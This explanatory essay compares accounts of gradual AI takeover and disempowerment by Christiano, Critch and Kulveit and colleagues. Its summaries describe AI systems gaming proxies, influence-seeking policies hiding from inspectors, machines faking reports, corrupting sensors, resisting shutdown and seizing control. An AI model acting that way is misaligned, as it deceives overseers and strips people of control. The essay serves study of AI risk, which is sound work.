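# From influence-seeking AI to incentive-driven drift in accounts of slow AI failure

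## Two explanations of how people could slowly lose control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, defines "loss of control" as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. The worry dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

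Two influential accounts of how people could lose control to AI describe a slower process than the one most discussions picture, in which an AI system turns on its makers. In a short 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described AI systems that chase measurable stand-ins for what people care about, and AI systems that gather influence for themselves. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that people could lose control permanently even if no AI system sought power. By October 2026 their idea had reached the mainstream press, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

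### The sudden takeover

The older explanation starts with an AI system that has a goal its makers did not intend. Whatever the goal is, the system can pursue it more reliably if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats one researcher's example of a machine whose only task is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." Philosophers call power an "instrumentally convergent" goal because it is useful to agents with very different final aims.

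*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines this argument as Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith developed it, and lays out its main steps. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power, which will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that humanity's future is ruined for good.

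Those steps don't determine how quickly people lose control. A sudden loss depends on an extra assumption, which Kulveit and colleagues identify as either a jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated betrayal by many systems at once.

Christiano opened his essay by writing that AI failure would probably not look like the stereotype of a "powerful, malicious AI system that takes its creators by surprise." But he expected events to come closer to that stereotype the faster AI progresses, with the same basic problems playing out inside one laboratory instead of across the world. He therefore disagreed with the stereotype mostly about pace and setting. Kulveit and colleagues depart from it further by describing a failure in which AI systems don't betray people.

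The international reports classify these scenarios differently, by whether the loss of control is active or passive. In active loss of control, AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or trust, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. The 2025 account describes passive loss of control. Christiano's essay doesn't fit neatly into either category, because half of it is about people relying on systems that optimize the wrong measure and half is about systems that work against people.

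Most research has been on active loss of control. The 2025 edition of the report noted that passive scenarios had received particularly limited study, and the 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control sets them aside in a footnote. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also covers only the active kind, because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. That reasoning is fair, but it leaves out the case Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which no system resists correction and people still cannot regain control.

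### The two accounts in brief

Christiano argues that people lose control because AI systems are not trying to do what people want. Machine learning improves a system by trial and error against a score, so it helps most with goals that people can measure over short periods. For example, it helps more with persuading Bob to vote for Alice than with helping him work out whether she would bring about the society he wants. As AI systems take over more decisions, measurable goals shape society and human intentions have less influence. Training may also produce systems that seek influence, and these will score well because doing a good job helps them gain it. In this scenario, people do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

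Kulveit and colleagues attribute the loss of control to institutions no longer needing people. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems could not run without human labor and thought. AI that does the work more competitively removes that dependence. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Decision-makers who keep humans involved lose out to those who do not. The problem also spreads, because companies that grow rich on automation can use the money to shape policy and public opinion in favor of more automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the predicted result as a systemic drift in which institutions slowly and more or less irreversibly stop serving human interests.

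### The vocabulary

A *principal* is the person or institution an AI system acts for. You are the principal when you ask your phone's assistant to book a train, but when you type a complaint to an airline's chatbot, the airline is the principal.

Christiano uses *intent alignment* to mean that an AI system is trying to do what its principal wants, as he explained in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The term describes the system's aims, not its competence. A shop assistant who sells you the wrong printer ink because he misremembers your printer model is still aligned, but one who recommends the expensive ink to earn a commission is misaligned, even if the ink fits. "Trying" is a loose word to use of software, so it is safest to read it as a claim about which outcomes the system's behavior steers toward when circumstances change.

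*Single-single alignment* is intent alignment between one AI system and one principal, leaving aside how multiple such pairs interact. For example, two neighbors in a boundary dispute can each have a lawyer who does exactly what the client asks, and still spend more on fees than the strip of land is worth.

The underlying distinction comes from Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which uses the word "delegation" and lets a well-organized institution count as a single principal. Krueger later co-wrote the 2025 paper. *ARCHES* already argues that a single pair of principal and AI system will not remain the only one for long, because once one party can delegate to a powerful AI system, others have a strong incentive to share or copy it. As a historical warning, it cites the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which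 it attributes to the trading algorithms of competing firms.

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people care about. A police force can bring down reported crime by preventing crime or by making crimes harder to report. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. The 2026 international report cites small-scale evidence of the same problem in AI, an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. That experiment falls far short of showing that a whole society could come to be run on bad proxies.

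*Disempowerment* is the loss of the ability to influence what happens. An elderly man whose relatives have taken over his bank account, house and medical decisions is disempowered even if he is well fed and kindly treated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same condition for humanity as a whole, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization. It counts the loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way of ever regaining that influence. In power concentration, by contrast, a few people gain control at the expense of the rest, so some humans remain in charge.

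A *threat model* is a causal account of how a harm comes about, specific enough that we can tell what would prevent it. A household might lose its savings to burglary or to inflation, and a better lock helps only against burglary. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, treats power-seeking AI and gradual disempowerment as separate threat models because the second could happen even if efforts to prevent the first succeed.

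The word *alignment* on its own causes the most confusion. It generally means that something acts in accordance with someone's interests or values, but definitions differ on whose. The 2025 international report called an AI system misaligned when its behavior conflicts with the intentions of its developers and users. A year later, the definition had widened to include, depending on the context, specific communities or society as a whole. An AI system that faithfully helps its owner at everyone else's expense is aligned under the narrower definition but can be misaligned under the wider one.

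Kulveit and colleagues extend the word "aligned" again, to cover whole societies as well as AI systems. They call an economy aligned with people when it tends to produce what is good for them. A village bakery is aligned with the village in this way because it needs the villagers' money and labor, whether or not anyone at the bakery loves them. If machines do the baking and other automated businesses become the paying customers, the bakery no longer has that reason to bake bread people like.

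AI can therefore be aligned while the economy is misaligned, and much of the dispute over the 2025 paper comes from these two senses of "misaligned". Readers who use the older sense are often unpersuaded. One reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, calls the risk "much less convincing if we remove misalignment".

### One company, three AI managers

Suppose the board of a furniture chain has an AI manager run the business. The directors want the firm to make money honestly and still exist in twenty years.

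Suppose the engineers trained the manager on quarterly profit because they could measure it. For a year or two, raising profit also means running the business well. Then the manager finds by trial and error that it earns more from a credit plan customers cannot easily cancel than from better sofas. Complaints rise, so the board adds customer satisfaction to the target, but this is another proxy, and the manager learns to survey the customers most likely to be satisfied. The board still meets every month and sees its best figures yet. Christiano's essay describes corporations progressing in the same way to manipulating consumers, capturing regulators and eventually extortion and theft, while advisers persuade the nominal owners that their money is having an effect on the world.

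A different manager might hit its targets and never touch the credit plan, because a well-behaved manager is given more to run. This manager is an *influence-seeking system*, meaning that its behavior tends to preserve and expand its own influence, whatever its final goal. To the board, it looks just like an honest manager as long as honesty serves that influence. Once it controls the accounts and the systems the board would need to replace it, it may no longer need to be honest. In Christiano's example, an automated corporation may "just take the money and run". He concedes that there is no clear line between this and a proxy that has broken down completely.

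The board could also lose control to the manager it wanted, one that tells the truth, explains itself as well as it can and carries out every instruction. At first the directors review each large decision, which takes two weeks. A rival chain, whose manager is just as obedient, has stopped reviewing decisions and reprices its whole range overnight. When the directors overrule their manager on a pricing plan they dislike, they lose customers to the rival. 80,000 Hours describes nearly this case: boards that change direction against the advice of their AIs see share prices plummet, because the AIs had the better strategy. So the directors move to monthly checks, then look only at exceptions. Eventually nobody at the company understands the supply contracts well enough to overrule anything, even though an audit of the manager would find nothing to fix. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes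 this kind of slide as "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

The obedient manager is limited evidence of human disempowerment. If the share price falls when directors interfere, the manager is presumably serving the shareholders well, and a board that has delegated to a loyal manager can at least try to take the job back. Humans would be disempowered only if something similar happened to the owners, regulators and voters behind the board, and happened nearly everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could, but that is a far bigger claim than the one about the furniture chain and needs its own evidence.

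### Motives, oversight and competition

The accounts differ most obviously in what the AI systems are trying to do. Christiano presents his two problems as the most important ones "if we fail to solve intent alignment". Solving it would remove both the manager that games its profit figure and the one that seeks influence, but not the obedient one. The 2025 account does not depend on the AI systems having bad motives, though it does not rule them out. An awkward case falls in between if the shareholders truly want nothing except reported profit. The profit-gaming manager is then doing what its principals want, and the fault lies with them or with the market.

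Oversight also fails differently in each case. *ARCHES* names three abilities people need to delegate safely: understanding what a system will do, instructing it, and retaining or regaining control when those two fail, for instance by shutting it down. The profit-gaming manager is given the wrong instruction at the start and then acts in ways the board can no longer understand. The influence-seeking manager tries to undermine the board's power to shut it down. With the obedient manager, the directors formally have all three abilities but lose them through lack of use, because using them costs too much.

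In both accounts, competition puts those who slow down at a disadvantage, but it plays a different role in each. In Christiano's essay, it mainly explains why people fail to stop, since states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. The profit-gaming manager would keep gaming profits even without a rival chain. In the 2025 account, competition drives the whole process. Without a rival to fear, the obedient manager's board could keep its two-week reviews indefinitely, though it might still let them lapse out of trust or laziness.

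## The 2019 account: measurable proxies and influence-seeking systems

*What failure looks like* has two parts. Part I, "going out with a whimper", is about measurable proxies. Part II, "going out with a bang", is about influence-seeking systems and the crisis after which no one can control them. Christiano expected the two problems to interact. He also wrote that none of his concerns was novel.

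### Why trial and error favors measurable goals

Winning Bob's vote is one of many goals that suit trial and error better than their worthier counterparts. A charity can send out fifty versions of a fundraising letter and learn within a month which one brings in the most money. It can't learn in the same way which version gives donors the truest picture of its work, because donations don't show how accurately donors understand that work.

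Christiano lists several such pairs. It is easier to reduce someone's feeling of uncertainty than to increase their knowledge, and easier to increase their wealth on paper than their actual control over resources. Institutions already favor the easier goal in each pair. Christiano argues that machine learning would widen the gap because it can test a huge number of strategies. AI risk researcher Sam Clarke adds a practical reason in *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, one of two commentaries Clarke wrote on the essay. Training takes a lot of feedback, and developers can collect far more of it on measurable objectives.

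A commenter asked Christiano why AI would make matters worse, since people and companies already chase measurable targets. He answered that "machine learning" mostly refers to techniques that try many things and do more of what works. He was forecasting what would probably go wrong with those techniques, and he agreed that advanced AI need not have the same bias. Part I therefore depends on AI continuing to favor goals that are easy to measure. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* identifies the same premise, that the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals is much larger for machine learning than for human institutions, but is not persuaded that Part I is likely enough to worry about.

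In Christiano's story, the proxies work well at first. An automated police service meant to reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security starts by policing better, but eventually gets its results by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Lawmaking follows the same path, and laws that only have to appear to address real problems end up weakening people's ability to see what the problems are.

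### A toy calculation

How much of this harm follows from using a proxy, and how much needs a separate assumption? A small calculation with hypothetical numbers helps to answer that. Suppose a company tries out some strategies and adopts whichever gets the highest score, where

score = V + G

V is the strategy's real value to customers. G is gaming, meaning whatever raises the score without helping anyone. Across the strategies the company might try, V and G follow independent bell curves with a mean of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 3, respectively. Strategies therefore differ three times as much in how well they game the score as in how much they help customers.

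The variances add up to 1 + 9 = 10, so the score has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16. Real value contributes one tenth of the variance. For bell curves, this means that on average one tenth of a winning score is real value and nine tenths is gaming. The best of 10 random draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 lies about 3.24 above it. Multiplying these out gives the averages for the winning strategy:

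| Strategies tried | Real value (V) | Gaming (G) | Net value if each unit of gaming destroys 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.49 | about 4.4 | about −0.4 |
| 1,000 | about 1.0 | about 9.2 | about −0.8 |

Searching harder roughly doubles the real value, so the customers are better off with the more heavily optimized strategy, even though most of its score is fake. They would do better still if the company could select on real value directly, which would yield about 1.5 from 10 strategies and 3.2 from 1,000. The shortfall grows from about 1 to about 2.2, which is the widening gap Christiano described, but it is a much milder problem than a catastrophe.

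Optimization does actual harm only if gaming destroys value. If each unit of gaming destroys 0.2 units of value, the net result is negative and gets worse with more search (last column), so the company would do better to pick a strategy at random. The break-even point is one ninth, or about 0.11, because the winning strategy has nine units of gaming for every unit of value. If gaming does less damage than that, more optimization still helps people on balance.

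Christiano's examples contain the extra premise, since theft, coercion and manipulation all hurt somebody. But the essay gives no way to estimate whether real proxies fall above or below the break-even point. The calculation also keeps the mix of value and gaming the same however hard the company searches, whereas Christiano seems to expect honest improvements to run out first. If he is right, heavy optimization does more damage than the table suggests.

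*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) discusses a real case in which this is hard to tell. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and the results affect officers' promotion and pay. In one year, by Clarke's account, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the drop at around 40%. A 40% drop would still be a large improvement, as in the table's second column. But Clarke thinks CompStat may have left cities less safe than they would have been otherwise, since departments introduced other successful measures at the same time, and since underreporting and unjust targeting harmed people. The figures come from a podcast, so they can't settle the matter. Clarke's other example is the pressure on academics to publish, which does some harm to research but is plausibly still worth having.

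### Why people might fail to repair the damage

For a while, people can fix the proxies. If they notice, for example, that complaints have fallen because complaining has become harder, they change the measure or ban the practice that distorted it. As the systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out unaided which fixes will help, so they choose those by trial and error as well.

Someone then has to judge whether the repairs worked. Suppose a regulator uses AI to stamp out manipulative advertising and judges it by the number of confirmed cases each year. The number falls if advertisers manipulate fewer people, but also if manipulation becomes harder to confirm, which the advertisers' own AI systems are already trying to achieve. Meanwhile, the overall figures look good because the systems pursue the appearance of prosperity, among other goals. Christiano expected thoughtful people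 to disagree in good faith about whether the AI systems' aims were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

People who disliked the result could, in principle, switch the systems off. Christiano explains only briefly why such attempts would fail, saying that millions of systems pursuing simple goals would collectively work against large-scale repairs. Clarke's 2020 commentary tries to explain the failure more fully with five mechanisms.

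Competition is one pressure against giving up these systems. A police chief who gives up a cheap predictive system may see reported crime rise and lose the job. Companies that profit from the systems lobby against limits on them, and honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong slows a joint response. Clarke thinks these pressures mainly cause delay, and attributes the permanence of the loss to dependency and to opposition from the AI systems themselves.

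To illustrate dependency, Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that using electricity would make the distant future worse. People would look for modifications and try to discredit the study, but they would be very unlikely to give it up. If AI systems replace most doctors and lawyers, the schools that train human ones close, and returning to human professionals gets harder every year.

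Opposition depends on how general the AI systems are. A police system that only has to minimize complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A system with broader abilities and a longer time horizon could divide the movement against it, or cut off funding for research on systems that pursue what people actually want. In a comment on Clarke's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also thought that dependency and opposition explained most of the risk.

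Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Tribes that sold land to the British got guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed, so each tribe had good reason to trade. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once they had established themselves, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war, and by 1872 they had a substantial say over the country's future.

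Shah found the analogy surprisingly good. It shows that a people can lose control through a series of trades that each made sense at the time. But the settlers had interests of their own from the beginning, so it provides little evidence about whether a badly chosen measure could have the same effect. Clarke treats the historical cases as suggestive and "far from decisive".

Christiano later wrote that he regards the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking is the main way the problem becomes permanent. This makes Part I less independent of Part II than the essay's layout suggests, although bad proxies can still do a lot of damage without power-seeking.

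The essay is also unclear about how bad the permanent outcome would be. Clarke considers outcomes ranging from human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people have repaired the proxies often enough to capture most of what they value. Clarke thinks Christiano meant something in between, where human values survive as one weak force among many. Clarke expects Part I to do less damage than Part II on average, because a system that pursues a crude version of human goals has at least some chance of leaving people alone.

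### Why training could select influence-seekers

Part II starts with things that tend to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies. Because their influence grows, they come to dominate the larger system they belong to unless something suppresses them.

Machine learning searches through a vast number of *policies*, which are rules for turning what a system observes into what it does. Training adjusts and keeps the ones that score well. Suppose a company trains an AI tutor on its pupils' exam results. One possible policy teaches well because it aims for good teaching. Another aims for something unrelated, but it models its situation well enough to predict that the company will keep using a tutor only if its pupils pass, so it teaches just as well. The company can't tell from the exam results which policy it has.

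A commenter on the essay found this circular and asked why it would matter that high scores also bring influence, since training rewards high scores anyway. A reply gave the example of a policy with the long-run goal of making paperclips. If it is competent, it can work out that scoring well in training is the way to get paperclips later. It then scores well, and training keeps it for its performance, without having to reward influence as such.

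Clarke distinguishes this selection argument from the instrumental convergence argument, which starts with an arbitrary goal and works out what follows from it. In the selection argument, training removes arbitrary goals that don't lead to good performance, so influence-seeking goals make up a larger share of those that remain. The two arguments overlap more than Clarke allows, since the paperclip policy still has to reason from its goal to the usefulness of influence.

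The argument shows that influence-seekers could survive training, but not how often they would appear. Christiano's answer was "I don't know." Many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests that influence-seekers are more common among possible policies than policies that pursue the intended goal. But training improves policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from influence-seeking. Christiano worried that this protection would not last, because once a system is sophisticated enough, becoming slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as understanding the goal slightly better.

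Christiano found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it. One commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that scheming for influence takes extra computation, which developers could penalize to discourage it. No experiments supported these judgments in 2019, but researchers have since begun to test directly for reward-seeking.

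Testing for good behavior might not help. If a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice and straightforward becomes the best way to get responsibility. A careless test can even make things worse, because an influence-seeking system will try harder than an honest system to pass it.

Christiano calls attempts to find and remove influence-seekers "immune systems". They work only while the inspector understands more than the system under inspection. Otherwise the system could hide its influence-seeking, as an accountant might hide money from an auditor. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people will need AI inspectors, and training can produce influence-seeking inspectors the same way it produces influence-seeking tutors.

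### How the breakdown ends recovery

At first, influence-seeking systems gain ground by being useful. They earn money for their owners, give sensible policy advice and try to make people happy. Now and then one fails badly. For example, if operators catch a law enforcement system misbehaving, it might seize resources and try to stop them from shutting it down.

Such incidents could warn people in time. But reducing dependence on AI is expensive, so societies may not act until they have seen a serious failure. If they get good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one.

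The danger is greatest when people could no longer recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems fail together. Until then, an influence-seeking system benefits from behaving well, because people can still replace it if it misbehaves. Once people could not recover from such a failure, the system may gain more by controlling what is left after a catastrophe than by continuing to cooperate.

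Christiano expected the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a local shock causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures make the disturbance larger, which pushes other systems further from their training conditions, and they start to fail too. People panic and stop doing their jobs. Much of this cascade could happen among systems that are merely brittle, and Christiano admits that in the short run it might look like any other collapse of a complex system. Unlike other collapses, it would leave people sharing the world with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't remove.

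The same loss could happen without visible destruction. Military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens. Any response they tried would have to go through the same automated institutions.

A commenter questioned whether the systems would all turn at the same time, since the most influential ones have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so have reason to police each other. Every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, and the world might not recover, but nobody expects that to happen. Another commenter replied with China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without any strong agreement between them. That example shows that mass defection doesn't need a central plan, but whether AI systems would find themselves in a similar position depends on how much power each one has and how many others would oppose it.

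The essay gives few of those details. One reader who reread it for examples of influence-seeking complained that it doesn't specify whether AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure for a failure to be unrecoverable. Christiano wrote a more detailed story in 2021.

### What the essay assumes about alignment

Both parts assume that people fail to solve intent alignment. One early reader missed that condition, took the essay as a general account of AI risk, and listed dangers it had left out. Christiano replied that several of these were different problems that solving intent alignment would not fix by itself, including AI-driven persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane and locking in bad values too early. He also wrote in the comments that, in his median expectation, people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. So the essay describes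 the forms he thought failure would most likely take, though he considered failure less likely than success.

Clarke was less sure that the condition matters so much. In a footnote to the 2020 commentary, Clarke wrote that Part I might happen even if intent alignment were satisfactorily solved, but left discussion of that possibility for another time.

In Part II, Christiano wrote that the concern applies equally whether the reasoning happens inside one AI system or is spread across "a whole economy of interacting agents". The trial and error could be machine training, or it could be engineers adjusting an automated company until it performs better. An influence-seeker could then be a network of firms, software and contracts that keeps expanding, even if inspectors found nothing wrong with any program in it.

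This comes close to the 2025 account, in which Kulveit and colleagues write that the effect may need no "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". The remaining difference is that Christiano's network would get around attempts to suppress it, whereas in the 2025 account, people and institutions need only follow their local incentives for the effect to occur.

### Military force and sudden loss

Readers have often taken the essay's scenarios to be milder than they are. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that its phrasing leads people to imagine the scenarios without robot armies. He argued that by the time AI systems are in conflict with humanity, every army that matters will be automated, so the systems will control or create military force that people can't defeat. He pointed to a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, which described the first scenario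 as human irrelevance and took "influence" in the second to mean skill at persuading people.

Christiano agreed about Part II. He replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by "influence", and that he could see why the word gave people the wrong idea. But he expected failure to come before a robot army could beat a united humanity, because there are easier ways for humanity to lose than in a clean war.

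He still defended Part I. He thought developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people, for instance by training them to produce outcomes that people rate as acceptable on video. Things could still go badly wrong while the videos looked fine. However, he conceded that Part I was misleading about time. It describes the period in which people could still have changed course, and that period might look short to an onlooker, with an AI takeover following perhaps a year or so later. The "slow" failure described in 2019 could therefore be over quite quickly.

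The 2025 paper makes a related mistake when it says that Christiano "makes the case that sudden disempowerment is unlikely". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected in a comment on the post by Kulveit and colleagues that Christiano's essay includes a scenario of sudden disempowerment. He reads Christiano as mostly arguing against a jump in capabilities that takes AI's creators by surprise. On this reading, people could still lose control suddenly when everyone already knows that AI systems are extremely powerful.

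Greenblatt is right. Part II describes a rapid transition to a world where "humans totally lose control", and the passage that the 2025 paper quotes from Christiano right after the disputed sentence includes the words "sudden breakdowns". Christiano has also given a talk on this kind of outcome, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. The mistake makes the essay look more like an early version of gradual disempowerment than it was. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* more carefully compares one version of the 2025 threat to "going out with a whimper" alone, perhaps with AI systems somewhat better aligned than Christiano assumed.

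## The 2021 stories that moved the cause from AI motives to competition

In a 2020 footnote, Clarke left open whether people could lose control even if developers solved intent alignment. In the spring of 2021, Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, published stories about that possibility in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Christiano objected in the comments. On April 7 he also published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had drafted it a few months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to release it.

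The two stories describe similar events. In both, automated factories make goods for other automated factories, people get richer, and nobody can say what the machines are for. Critch attributed this outcome to competition, while Christiano attributed it to the machines themselves.

### The production web

Critch's main story begins with software that analyzes a company's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job, including resolving some conflicts among staff. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated companies close deals fastest, and those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually these companies, which Critch calls the *production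 web*, can operate without any input from outside the group. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their human workers and given them very generous retirement packages.

At first people benefit, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies have replaced human-managed banks, which were too slow, with digital currencies, so regulators have no useful paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare, and consumers are doing very well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories and can't shut them down. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't, and humanity dies out.

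Critch retells this story with the roles changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on how each company benefits society. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries loosen theirs or lose significance. By then, shutting down the web would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In a fast version, software organizations that broker deals in a new digital currency start covering the Earth with factories early in their second year.

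### Outcomes that don't depend on who acts

These are all examples of what Critch calls a *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, a process that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

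Critch thinks a robust process usually has a control loop that keeps it on course, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure. If one company keeps its human managers, faster companies take its business, and the economy keeps automating. Aligning or shutting down one AI system would achieve little, because another would take over its role.

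His other main example is war. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks, and each threatens to answer an attack with total annihilation. In one version the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people watch the screens and have public orders to retaliate. A malfunction kills everyone in both versions, so keeping humans in the loop doesn't protect anyone if they are ordered to do what the machine would do.

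The idea had precedents. Critch cites the "ascended economy" that the blogger Scott Alexander described in 2016, a network of companies that runs without humans and gradually stops reflecting human values. A commenter pointed out that Philip K. Dick's story *Autofac* had imagined something similar in 1955. Critch thinks some RAAPs are worth promoting, such as a market in which regulators compete to control AI risks.

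The retellings don't show that real competition is this robust, since Critch wrote all of them and gave them the same ending. One commenter considered the post among the most important on the subject but was unconvinced by its assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel.

Critch allowed that explanations other than competition could also be correct. He compared the agent-focused and agent-agnostic views to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body at different levels. The agent-focused view suggests giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and the agent-agnostic view suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He thought both approaches were valuable and arguably necessary.

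### Machines that make everything look fine

In Christiano's story, people notice problems and respond sensibly for a long time. Machine learning runs factories, investment funds and defense planning, and soon nobody can judge its designs directly, so people judge them by results, such as whether money arrives in their accounts and whether cities survive in war games.

Early in the story, people catch the machines cheating. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it still look good. Each time, people fix the training. They penalize results that later turn out to be fraudulent, audit the auditors, and add a hundred cameras in case someone tampers with one.

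These fixes work, and they teach the machines to avoid anything that would ever cause a report of trouble. Meanwhile, machines come to run the cameras, communications and auditing. People train watchdog systems to warn them of danger, but a system trained to find frightening stories always finds one, and eventually nobody can tell real warnings from bogus ones. In the end, machines corrupt the sensors, seize the datacenters and permanently replace the training data with good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and none of this shows up in any report.

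Competition matters in this story too. For a while, people could still shut the machines down, but a country that did so alone would expect to become militarily irrelevant. Even so, Christiano wrote that "every single machine in the story is misaligned", rather than trying to help people and failing because of how it interacted with the others. He pointed to decisions such as hiding the Ponzi scheme, frightening or comforting people on request, and building weaknesses into the sensor network. An aligned watchdog would have explained to people, as well as it could, how the sensors were likely to fail.

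The word "outer" in the title means that the fault lies in the training target, not in a system learning some other goal during training. Christiano assumed that the machines learned the target faithfully, which he considered one of the least realistic parts of the story. Machines with other goals would probably turn on people sooner. He also said that alignment is harder in the story than he expected, society is more competent and the outcome is worse, so the story isn't a forecast.

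### Why would an aligned firm abandon its shareholders?

Vanessa Kosoy started the debate under Critch's post. She thought his stories described ordinary misalignment, in which the management software was not aligned with its owners' goals. Critch asked which decision showed this, and whether Kosoy was inferring it only from the bad ending.

Christiano then asked why any company aligned with its shareholders would aim to maximize production. He argued that an aligned company would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but would still use the proceeds for its owners. If food and oxygen were running out, its machines would work as hard to secure them as they did to secure electricity for the factories. If the company could foresee the outcome, an aligned chief executive would tell the board.

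Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now, since a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, or by locking in customers who also own its shares. This is a fair point about today's companies, but it doesn't explain why an AI system that understood what its owners wanted would do the same.

Critch answered that by this stage the chief executive no longer talks to the board often enough. At first the directors correct its decisions in regular "alignment check-ins", but they come to see these meetings as slow and bureaucratic and tell it to skip them. It may warn that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they reply, in Critch's words, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't strike a deal, and antitrust law may get in the way.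 Critch called this a bargaining failure and apologized for not having used the phrase in the stories.

Christiano disagreed that such a chief executive was aligned. He saw a clear case of misalignment in any system that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they really want, or that behaves well only when somebody can check.

Which of them is right depends on what the chief executive knows and tells the board between check-ins. Suppose it signs a contract that will drain the water supply of the town where the directors live:

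- If it knows that they would object and signs because nobody is looking, it isn't trying to do what they want, which makes it misaligned by the definition Christiano used on AXRP that year.
- If it honestly fails to foresee that they would mind, it is aligned but not competent enough to be left alone.
- If it warns them and they tell it to sign because a rival will drain the water anyway, it has followed its instructions, and only a deal with the rival would help.

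Critch's answer describes something like the last two cases. His original story is closer to the first, because he wrote that the companies' "true objectives" were opaque networks of parameters left over from early training. Christiano quoted that line and said it sounded like a direct statement that the companies were misaligned. Critch would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but accepted "misaligned".

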